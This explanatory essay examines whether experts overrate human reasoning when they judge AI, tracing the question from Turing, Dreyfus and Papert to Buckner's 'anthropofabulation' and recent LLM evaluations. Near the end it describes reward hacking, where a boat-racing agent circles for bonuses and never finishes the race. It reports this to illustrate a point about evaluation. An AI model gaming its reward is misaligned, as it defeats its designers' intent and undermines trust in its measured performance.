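# Whether experts overrate human reasoning when they judge AI, and whether AI compares with the steam engine and the atomic bomb

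## What is claimed about human reasoning and about AI's place in history?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing software or proving theorems. Most of the systems now in the news are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Two claims about these systems often appear together. The first is that people, including experts, rate machines too low because they compare them with a flattering picture of human thought. The second is that AI is at least as important in history as the steam engine and the atomic bomb because it automates the thinking that produced them.

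Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the foundations of AI, holds versions of both views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reported that at a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton compared the reaction to AI with the reactions to Copernicus and Darwin. Hinton said that people insist there is something special about them, but he expects AI to match all of it eventually. Hinton (2025), in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, ranked AI above computers and the internet and called it "perhaps" comparable to the Industrial Revolution, only much faster.

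The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026) reports that current LLMs can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation, but that small changes to a task can still cause them to make mistakes. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published what he says is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and credited Anthropic's model Claude with the crucial steps. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reported that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. However, the newspaper's *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Alpöge had released only computer code, with no proof that a person could read.

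### The claim about human reasoning

A dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the claim. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In June 2025 researchers at Apple gave this and similar puzzles to "reasoning models", LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc version almost never. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as strong evidence that LLMs are not a direct route to general intelligence, since a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle and Herbert Simon solved it with a program in 1957. Other readers objected that many people fail at eight discs too. The shortest solution for *n* discs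 takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight, and a single illegal move makes the attempt fail.

Marcus accepted the point about people but kept his verdict. He answered that people invented calculators because they make mistakes in long, tedious sums, and that a general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. A judge can therefore deliberately hold a machine to a higher standard than a person without overrating human reasoning. The claim about human reasoning is aimed at judges who do overrate it, and it combines three statements that need separate evidence.

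One claim is that people reason less well than judges of AI assume. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a blog post from earlier in the same dispute, describes human thought as a set of messy patterns that only approximate a clean model of the world, and only when they work well. On that view, a machine's silly mistakes do not prove that it lacks something people have. To illustrate this, the blogger put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old. Larson disagrees in *The AI Enthusiasts Fantasy*, and counts the habit of labelling human reasoning "cognitive bias" among the experts' own biases. Deciding between these views requires tests of people, but the results alone would not show how anyone judges a machine.

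A further claim is that judges measure AI against this inflated picture of human reasoning. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this could happen in a test of grammar. An examiner might expect near-perfect accuracy from a neural network before granting it a human-like command of the rules, while ignoring the mistakes people make on the same sentences. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this habit "anthropofabulation". Finding out how common it is requires comparing the scores judges demand of machines with the scores people get.

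That second figure is a human baseline, the measured score of a stated group of people on the same test that the AI system takes. It applies only to the group tested, so a reading test given to twelve-year-olds doesn't provide a baseline for their teachers. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, *We're already living in a sci-fi world* gives an average of 88.9% for people, against 43.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 and 70.8% for its GPT-5 of August 2025. GPT-5 was behind people, but a judge who assumed that people score 100% would have thought it much further behind than it was.

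The remaining claim is that an inflated picture of human reasoning causes people who judge AI to underrate it, but other things could also cause this. Nathan Meikle, who studies business at the University of Kansas, found in experiments that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to expect steady addition from a process that keeps multiplying, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. Someone with a very low opinion of human reasoning could make the same mistake.

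Judging AI by human standards can also lead people to overrate it. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) hypothesises that people predict what an AI system will do with the same mental model they use for other people, and so expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for the machine. Someone who reasons this way and sees a system solve a difficult equation will trust it with easy tasks, which it may then fail. If they first see it fail an easy task, they will assume it can't solve the equation either.

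### Competence, performance and two opposite mistakes

Whether failure at eight discs shows a lack of ability depends on the distinction between performance and competence, which cognitive scientists took from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is what it can do under ideal conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates the gap with two students whose marks alone would mislead a teacher: one who knows the material but fails from nerves, and one who does not know it but passes by cheating.

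The puzzle dispute is about whether the models lacked the ability under test or failed because of an auxiliary factor, something outside that ability, like an answer booklet with too few pages. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that such puzzles can be made harder until the models run out of output tokens, the pieces of text in which an LLM writes its answer. That limit would be an auxiliary factor. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple paper, gave Marcus a reason to think the trouble went deeper. His team also gave the models the solution procedure, so that they only had to follow the steps, and the models did no better. But writing out a supplied solution takes as many moves as writing out one's own, so this result is evidence against the idea that the models merely failed to discover the method, and weaker evidence about limits on length.

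One mistake in judging AI is anthropomorphism, which means crediting a machine or animal with human qualities without sufficient evidence. A dog owner may be doing this when they read guilt about a chewed shoe into the dog's lowered head. Fluent text can prompt the same response, and Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* warns that it lets users forget that an LLM only imitates an understanding of the world. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. Hinton speaks of AI systems as "beings", but Marcus, in a rebuttal that Lichtenberg quotes, calls them "interactive fiction". People may also overrate AI without attributing a mind to it. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI* argues that users share the outputs that astonish them, so public opinion forms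 around a system's best results rather than its usual ones.

Anthropocentric bias is the opposite error of applying human standards to a non-human system without justifying them, and so missing abilities that the system has. For example, a visitor might decide that a dog cannot recognise its owner because it ignores her photograph, when the dog recognises her by smell. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers lean towards this error with LLMs, because they readily suspect that a good score overstates a model's ability but seldom ask whether a bad score understates it. They support this with worked examples, not a count of studies. They also suspect that the motive is a reasonable wish to resist anthropomorphism. If so, some experts underrate machines mainly out of caution, rather than because they overrate people.

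### Which experts

The word "expert" covers people who know different things. An AI researcher knows how the systems work. A forecaster makes dated predictions that can later be checked. A professional in a field where AI is tested, such as a doctor or a mathematician, knows what good work in that field looks like but may know little about AI. Hinton writes that "most experts" expect AI to become much smarter than people at almost everything within 20 years, but he does not say which kind of expert he means.

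The expectations about the Riemann hypothesis collected by Hindustan Times illustrate the difference. Some forecasters had predicted that it would remain unsolved until 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October 2026 that people and AI together might solve it by 2050. If Alpöge's proof holds, the forecasters were off by about nine years and Tao's date was even later, though he offered it as a possibility, not a firm prediction. Neither error would show that anyone overrated human reasoning, because everyone concerned knew that mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years.

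### The claim about history

To illustrate the comparison with steam, Hinton said in an interview reported in Morning Star's *We must be very careful about speed of AI development* that human strength came to matter less in the Industrial Revolution because machines could dig ditches, and that machines are now replacing ordinary intelligence in the same way. *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes the film director Christopher Nolan as saying that AI researchers call the present an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the wartime project to build the atomic bomb.

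Comparing AI with the steam engine is a different claim from comparing it with the atomic bomb. The steam comparison means that AI will spread through the economy and raise output. Economists use the term general-purpose technology for an invention that industries across the economy use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is a familiar example. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks AI probably qualifies, but describes its contribution to productivity so far as modest. The productivity gains from steam also took decades to arrive. Researchers can test the steam comparison against figures on adoption and output.

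The comparison with the bomb is about sudden and dangerous power, so evidence for it would have to show what AI systems or their owners could destroy, how abruptly they would gain that power and who would control it. Much of the current case consists of warnings. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, and *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that there is a new arms race under a small scientific elite. AI could resemble only the steam engine, for instance if it spread slowly and did little harm, or only the bomb, if it gave a few people a terrible weapon and added almost nothing to national income.

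Some people go further and place AI above both the steam engine and the atomic bomb. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that AI could soon contribute more to progress than anything else in nearly every field, far outperform the best humans and take over AI research itself. Testing that claim requires a scale that can measure both an engine that raised output over generations and a weapon that changed war within days. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on technology policy at Oxford, says that past revolutions are poor guides to AI's speed and scale, and that comparing AI with them gives a false sense of security.

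### Why the two claims come together

The claim that experts overrate human reasoning can be used to argue for AI's historical importance. If ordinary human reasoning is a low standard, machines will reach it sooner than people who rate it highly expect. Human reasoning produced the steam engine and the bomb, so a machine that reasons as well as people would automate the source of such inventions and be more important than any one of them. Hinton made an economic version of this argument to Global News, likening the coming disruption to the Industrial Revolution and saying AI could leave average human intelligence not "worth much anymore".

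Each step is open to question. The argument moves from ordinary reasoning to the reasoning of inventors, but the people who designed the atomic bomb were not average. Hinton himself wrote in 2025 that AI was about as creative as an average person and nowhere near Newton or Shakespeare. A lower estimate of average human reasoning makes it easier for AI to match the average person, but no easier to match Newton. The Riemann proof, if it stands, suggests that AI may not reach average ability before exceptional ability, and may do exceptional work in one field while still failing at ordinary tasks in another.

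The two claims are also in tension. If people reason badly but still built steam engines and atomic bombs, much of the credit must go to other things, such as trial and error, written records, workshops, laboratories and money. A machine that automates reasoning would then automate a smaller share of invention than the argument requires. Kishtainy also objects that much of the economy is physical, so a full takeover would require machines that can poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. The economist William Nordhaus tested the conditions under which self-improving machines would make growth soar, and found that most were far from being met.

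## How have people judged thinking machines since the 1950s?

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the British mathematician Alan Turing observed that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He argued that someone who has worked out the rules behind its behaviour will be less inclined to call it intelligent than someone who hasn't. He suggested an experiment in which a weak chess player faces an opponent in another room, who is either a second weak player or a person mechanically following written instructions for choosing moves. Turing thought the first player might find it hard to tell which.

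Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he developed this set-up into the Turing test and answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was the hope that they can't. He traced it to the wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and expected it to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do. He thought it called for consolation rather than refutation. Another objection was that mathematical logic proves there are questions a given machine can't answer correctly. Turing replied that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's errors. His replies are an early version of the claim that people overrate human reasoning when they judge machines, but he was guessing at their motives and had no measurements.

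Around 1960, Paul Armer, head of computing at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, collected more objections in *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, reprinted in a 1963 anthology. One, which he called "superexcellence", was to compare a machine with the best that people can do. His example was a discussant who would not grant that machines think until one had proved Fermat's last theorem. No person had met that standard either. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the theorem for more than 300 years, and Andrew Wiles did not complete a proof until 1994.

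Armer admitted that he had once shared the sceptics' negative view, and he blamed it partly on supporters of AI who made exaggerated claims.

### Dreyfus's case against digital computers

Armer gave a platform to the best-known sceptic of the period, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer brought Dreyfus to RAND believing he would be an impartial critic. Dreyfus wrote a paper attacking the foundations of the field. Armer delayed it, then decided that disliking its conclusion did not justify withholding it.

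*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) begins with four predictions that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, made in 1957. Simon expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found to have real aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

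Dreyfus compared these forecasts with results and found early success followed by stagnation. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but the chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and a leading researcher in that area now called the outlook grim. Dreyfus insisted that he was judging the field only against its own researchers' expectations.

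Dreyfus's explanation was that people process information in three ways that a digital computer cannot. One is "fringe consciousness", or background awareness of things outside the centre of attention. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece, and only then starts working through possible moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had also found the rook by counting out. Another is telling what is essential to a problem from what is accidental, which lets people see the problem's structure before they try any steps.

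Dreyfus called the third "ambiguity tolerance", and illustrated it with the idea of danger in chess. A player decides whether a piece is in danger only as precisely as the current move requires. He argued that a program with a fixed definition of danger would play crudely, while one designed to take everything into account would go round in a circle, because the danger to one piece depends on the danger to others.

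Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought digital computers could manage rote association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal systems, such as logic or noughts and crosses. He expected little progress in complex formal systems like chess, which have too many possible sequences of moves to check them all, and none in informal activities, such as understanding language in context, answering riddles or recognising distorted patterns. Armer had described intelligence as a continuum and saw no evidence that machines were near any upper limit on it. Dreyfus replied that the areas were separate and the boundary was near. He compared researchers who took success in one area as progress towards the others to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be on his way to the moon.

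Dreyfus limited his claim to digital computers. He accepted that the brain is a device that produces intelligent behaviour, and did not argue that no machine could ever think. He also thought that a chess player who could leave a machine to work through the possible moves would be a formidable opponent. He did not start from an inflated standard, and criticised other philosophers and theologians for arguing about love and moral choice when nobody had yet built a machine with the simple abilities of children and some animals.

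### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, angrily rejected Hubert Dreyfus's arguments. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) argued that robots seem absurd to people because of two errors that reinforce each other by exaggerating the gap between humans and machines. The first is that people describe themselves as more capable than they are, for example by claiming to take account of an "infinity of facts". Papert called this the superhuman human fallacy, and it is close to what Buckner later named anthropofabulation. The second is that people imagine programs to be far simpler than the ones programmers routinely write.

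Papert's example of the first error was a bet on a horse race. Dreyfus had written that there are always more factors to consider, such as whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just fought with the owner, and that a machine that leaves some out to finish its calculation will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert agreed, but pointed out that everyone who bets on horses will also sometimes do worse than some other intelligent human. He accused Dreyfus of using "intelligence" to mean an infallible kind that people don't have either in his proof that digital machines can't be intelligent, but the ordinary human kind in his criticism of AI researchers.

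Papert's examples of the second error were more technical. Dreyfus had argued that a computer could not work out the meanings of words from their context, because each word's meaning helps determine the others. Papert replied that by this reasoning nobody could solve the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99, whose solution is *x* = 100 and *y* = 1, since each unknown depends on the other. He used the term "unthinkable fallacy" for declaring a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out.

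Dreyfus's poor grasp of programs could also lead him to overestimate machines. He wrote that in draughts "one can explore all possibilities" to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert showed that this was absurd even if players had only five legal moves per turn, which would give 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. A computer examining a million sequences per second would need three years to choose one move.

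One of the disputed cases is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the short strokes at their ends. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the lines point by point would correctly perceive them as equal, yet he took people's susceptibility to the illusion as evidence of a richer way of processing information. Papert answered that some real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction. A judge who takes mistakes as a sign of stupidity only when machines make them, and as a sign of depth in people, will favor people whatever the evidence.

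Papert also wanted to know how well people perform. He admitted he had little information about how people recognise faces, but the studies he knew suggested that they are wrong to think they respond to the whole face. Untrained people often relied heavily on certain features, and training them to look at specific features seemed to help. He proposed comparing machines with people who have roughly equal knowledge, such as a chess program with a beginner or a theorem-proving program with a second-year high-school student. He said the computer would win such contests, but he gave no scores.

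Papert's reply to Dreyfus is stronger on programs than on people. Papert said he would spend little time on Dreyfus's picture of humanity, because it would lead to too much verbal argument, and would concentrate on the picture of programming, where he thought no argument was possible. He also had colleagues and a field to defend. He showed that Dreyfus used a superhuman standard in particular passages, but not how many other critics did.

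### Where each was borne out

While another of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program beat him soundly. A newsletter then printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's own remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

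Over the following decades, digital computers did much of what Dreyfus had thought was beyond them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, also cite useful machine translation and routine face recognition. They say Dreyfus kept mistaking what Papert called a "theory barrier", a gap in current knowledge, for a "Turing barrier", something no finite machine can ever do. Papert had also complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do, and much of the later progress came from such increases.

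Dreyfus was right about Simon's deadline, since no computer was chess champion by 1967 or for 30 years afterwards. He was also right that much human skill is hard to write down as explicit rules. Stager and Martinez concede this, although they side with Papert. Today's translation and image-recognition systems learn mostly from examples, and Dreyfus had said that people learn informal activities from examples too. But he inferred that machines would need "computers of an entirely different sort" to learn this way, and today's systems run on digital computers.

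Papert was wrong about learning machines. He dismissed the "romantic kind of cyberneticist" who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising devices. LLMs are neural networks, which start with random connection strengths and adjust them during training. But Papert also expected a truly intelligent system to be very large and to depend on a great deal of knowledge, and both expectations have held up well.

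In 2026, Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why is a 60-year-old AI argument going viral?* reported that Dreyfus's paper was spreading on social media, along with a legend that his MIT colleagues refused to eat lunch with him. Stager and Martinez think many people share the paper because they like its conclusion, which is what Papert said of its admirers in 1968. Stager and Martinez are hardly neutral either, as the newsletter describes Papert as a friend and mentor. Quillette's *ChatGPT 5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence* (2025) had already presented Gary Marcus as a successor to Dreyfus. The two are more alike in their isolation than in their theories, because Dreyfus attacked programs built from symbols and rules, while Marcus wants to combine such programs with neural networks.

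The computer scientist Peter Denning has made a similar argument about tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but can't fully put into words. SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence* describes his example, Cyc, a project that spent 40 years recording common sense as statements a computer could use. It reached 25 million entries, which Denning says were still not enough to make a program an expert. This is good evidence that nobody can write out common sense in full, but much weaker evidence about LLMs, because their makers did not try to write it out.

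### The AI effect

Papert noticed that a determined sceptic never has to give in. If a program plays chess well, the sceptic can say that it did not learn the game. If it did learn, the sceptic can object that it learned under special conditions and not by free conversation in English, and can always add another condition. This pattern is called the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

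Several people close to the field have complained that people stop crediting machines with intelligence once they succeed at a task. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested that "intelligence" is just our name for the mental processes we don't yet understand. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, described critics responding to each new success by saying that it wasn't thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it mere computation. Turing remarked in 1948 that people lose the temptation to see intelligence in a performance when they learn the rules behind it, which offers an explanation that doesn't involve hostility to machines.

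These complaints come from people with an interest in AI getting credit, and anecdotes are easy to collect. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University published an experimental test in 2023. They first found out which attributes people regard as distinctively human and which they think humans share with AI. Some participants then read about advances in AI while others read about something else, and both groups rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the other group did.

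This supports part of the story, since news about machines can lead people to place more weight on the human attributes that machines seem to lack. However, the participants rated human attributes, not machines, so someone could show this effect and still give an AI system full credit for its chess. The experiment is also weak evidence about AI researchers and other experts, who would already be familiar with AI before reading a short article about it.

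### Overrating machines

People have also expected too much of machines for just as long. Simon's chess prediction came true after 40 years instead of ten. In 1996 a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but the result was arguably not important enough to satisfy his second prediction. Most theories in psychology are still not computer programs. In 1958 Simon, Newell and Shaw had repeated the predictions about mathematics and music, and wrote that fulfilling them would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

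Other AI researchers also overrated what would come next, even though they knew more about the programs than almost anyone. Dreyfus quotes Herbert Gelernter, who built a program that proved theorems in geometry. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky said in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", and Simon expected that by 1985 machines would do any work a man can do. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

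Dreyfus accused Simon of publishing a misleading article in 1962 about a program for playing chess endings, instead of admitting how badly his chess machine had performed. Papert showed that Dreyfus had misread the article. It was about human subjects who followed a set of rules to find winning combinations, and a few months later Newell, Shaw and Simon described the existing chess programs as mediocre. So Simon was not hiding his difficulties. But Papert also claimed that one could more easily accuse AI's leaders of underestimating the potential of their work, which is hard to reconcile with the 1957 predictions.

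People also exaggerated machines' achievements when they retold them. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote in a review that Gelernter's program had discovered a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The short, clever proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image. Dreyfus found that Pappus had published it around AD 300. According to Papert, the story began at a 1956 meeting where people got the proof by working through some rules of Minsky's by hand, before anyone had written a program.

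Simple programs could also impress people who had no stake in the field. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that picked out key words in what a user typed and turned them into a reply. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, so a user who mentioned their mother might get a question about their family. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in it. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

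This tendency to read understanding into a program's output became known as the ELIZA effect. The term still appears in criticism of AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a keyword for an article arguing that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. The ELIZA effect also complicates Turing's explanation of how people judge machines, because the secretary knew she was typing to a program and still wanted privacy. The same person can show both the AI effect and the ELIZA effect. For example, someone might refuse to call a chess program intelligent but still confide in a chatbot.

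### When is it fair to change the test?

People who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts mean that sceptics accept a test until a machine passes it and then demand a different one. The accusation is fair if the machine's success is the only reason for the change, but not if the way the machine passed shows that the test did not measure what everyone thought and the sceptics would apply the new test to people as well.

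Chess gives some support to both sides. Simon and Dreyfus disagreed about almost everything else, but both thought playing chess well would take more than brute calculation. Simon hoped to find the rules of thumb that masters use, and Dreyfus believed masters rely on fringe consciousness. Deep Blue contained plenty of chess knowledge from human experts, but it also searched around 200 million positions a second. Anyone who concluded that chess was a poorer test of general intelligence than they had supposed was learning from the evidence, but had still made a wrong prediction about chess.

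Papert had put that point to Dreyfus in 1968. Dreyfus was demanding more than ordinary human ability if he discounted Greenblatt's program because it was not world champion. If the program did count, the reasoning that had led him to set the limit on machines so low had failed in the one case anyone could check, so there was little reason to trust it about translation or vision.

Choosing a test in advance helps prevent people from changing the standard for thinking once a machine meets it. Dreyfus quotes Armer's proposal to pick a clearly defined task that only people can do at present, and that therefore "incontestably" takes thinking, but that machines might eventually do. Dreyfus offered his informal activities as such tasks and said that digital computers would never manage them. To his credit, he committed to this prediction in advance, and machines have since done enough of the things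 he listed to refute it.

The Turing test is harder to settle. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes the positions people now take. Some believe that LLMs have passed the test and infer that they show signs of thinking. Others agree that LLMs have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and still others deny that they have passed at all. ELIZA gave people a reason in 1966 to doubt that passing requires intelligence. If a few rules for rearranging sentences can make someone feel understood, then fooling a judge in conversation may reveal as much about the judge as about the machine. Sceptics who made this argument before LLMs existed have not changed their standard by repeating it now.

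Work on the Erdős problems raises the same question in mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online database that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the unsolved problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Weil withdrew the claim.

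Tony Feng and colleagues made a more careful attempt in early 2026. They ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems that the database listed as open and had human experts check the promising answers. Of the 13 problems they reported results on, five had solutions that appeared to be new and eight already had answers in the literature. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

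"Solves open problems" was therefore a worse test than it sounded, and saying so is not bias against machines. A student who found a forgotten proof in a library would get credit for finding it but not for proving the theorem, and the same rule would have kept Ashby from making his mistake about Pappus. It would be bias, though, to dismiss the five new solutions by assuming that any problem a machine could solve must have been easy. Anyone can check how obscure a problem was, without knowing who or what solved it, by asking how many mathematicians had tried. Obscurity could not explain away a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if Alpöge's turns out to be correct.

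## What makes a comparison between a person and a machine unfair?

Psychologists who study animals encountered unfair comparisons long before anyone tested an LLM. Experiments that compared chimpanzees with human children often gave the children better conditions. A child might sit on a parent's lap and interact with another human, while the chimpanzee sat behind Plexiglas and interacted with a stranger of another species. Researchers also gave children objects familiar from their own culture and chimpanzees artificial objects they had never seen. If the children did better, nobody could tell whether they were cleverer or just more comfortable with the setting and the objects.

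Cameron Buckner introduced the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for a bias that leads researchers to overlook such differences. Researchers with this bias define a mental ability by the way humans have it and exaggerate how well humans perform. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner argues that people who picture human thought as rational and self-contained do not expect a child's success to depend on sitting on a familiar person's lap. He accepts that a human-centred definition is sometimes unavoidable, for example if only humans have grammar in the full sense, but he thinks the exaggeration is always a mistake. He proposes examining the human side of a comparison as sceptically as the other side.

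The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to this problem in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). In this approach, a machine that models a human ability should have the same underlying competence, but does not need to share every limit on human performance. One difficulty, according to Buckner, is that people can define a competence to suit their own interests. He cites critics who held that a system "really" learns only if it can justify what it has learned with formal definitions, a standard by which children do not really learn to walk.

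### Buckner's four rebuttals

Buckner looked for anthropofabulation in four common criticisms of deep neural networks, which pass signals through many layers of simple connected units. He was writing before ChatGPT, and most of his examples are programs that label images or play games, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Another example is AlphaFold, which in 2018 predicted the shapes of proteins better than human specialists did. He mentions GPT-3, from 2020, but deliberately leaves out language. He also leaves out the criticisms that networks can't combine ideas in new ways, can't transfer what they learn to very different tasks and can't tell causes from correlations. His rebuttals therefore don't address whether those criticisms apply to today's LLMs.

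Buckner does answer the criticism that networks need far more data than people. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on more than 160,000 recorded games and then had it play over 100 million games against itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people commonly undercount human experience by treating, for example, an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so in ten minutes the infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, many from different angles. Attention can start to shift to something new within 20 milliseconds, and counting one view per 20 milliseconds would give 30,000. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreams, sometimes in new combinations. Recordings from sleeping rats show them exploring maze routes they never took. Buckner concludes that the ten minutes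 might fairly count as tens of thousands of training examples.

A count of one is clearly too low, but the larger figure depends on how to count replays and very brief glimpses, which Buckner admits is hard to decide. An infant also learns less about toys in general from 7,000 views of one toy than it would from photographs of 7,000 different toys. In Go, Lee would have had to replay each of his games in his head about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's practice. Buckner thinks the brain can replay an experience many thousands of times, so this is possible, but it is assumed rather than measured.

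Critics also point out that people can learn to draw a new handwritten character from a single example. Buckner answers that people can do this only after years of practice outside the laboratory with other handwriting.

Critics also point to adversarial examples, which are images designed to fool a network. In the best-known case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. People could not see any difference, but a network that had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence labelled the new version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Networks also confidently label "rubbish images", patterns that seem meaningless to people. Critics conclude from these results that the networks never learned what objects such as pandas are.

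Zhou and Firestone tested part of this in 2019 by showing people rubbish images and asking them to guess, from a list, which label the machine had chosen. People guessed with high accuracy. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks seemed foolish partly because they always had to pick a label from a list, while a person can normally say a picture shows nothing. Buckner compares this to seeing a duck in an inkblot without believing it is one. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial examples and found that the networks could still classify ordinary photographs. When the team removed the features that made networks vulnerable, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, so those features seem to carry real information that people miss.

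The result with rubbish images suggests that the networks capture some of what people see. It explains less about the panda, since nobody can guess "gibbon" from noise they can't see. Buckner also accepts that the security problem remains, because someone could make a self-driving car misread a stop sign by putting a sticker on it.

A third complaint is that networks are black boxes. Buckner replies that people do not have reliable access to their own reasons either, and often invent plausible ones. They may even prefer invented reasons from machines. When Ehsan and colleagues had a program explain its moves in the video game Frogger, the more accurately the explanations described what had caused the moves, the less people liked them. Opacity is therefore weaker evidence that networks differ from minds, but Buckner allows that we may have good reasons to demand more of machines than of people.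 A bank that uses one program to reject thousands of loan applications might reasonably have to explain more than a single clerk would.

Programs are also criticized for reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing what their designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI described a program for the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* that kept circling to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner's human equivalent comes from *Fallout 4*, in which players could spend twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned them a little experience. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, and designers usually respond by changing the rules. But a player who builds statues all day can usually also play the game properly. We can't tell from the boat's circling whether the program could have learned to race. OpenAI would have to change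 the reward to find out.

### Hidden obstacles and unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf apply similar reasoning to LLMs in their 2026 article in *Computational Linguistics*. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking the possibility that a model failed because of an auxiliary factor rather than because it lacked the ability being tested. An earlier draft tied competence to "ideal" conditions, but the published version uses "fair testing conditions". They made clear that they wanted to rule out conditions in which a system succeeds only by luck, for instance because the right answers happen to be common words.

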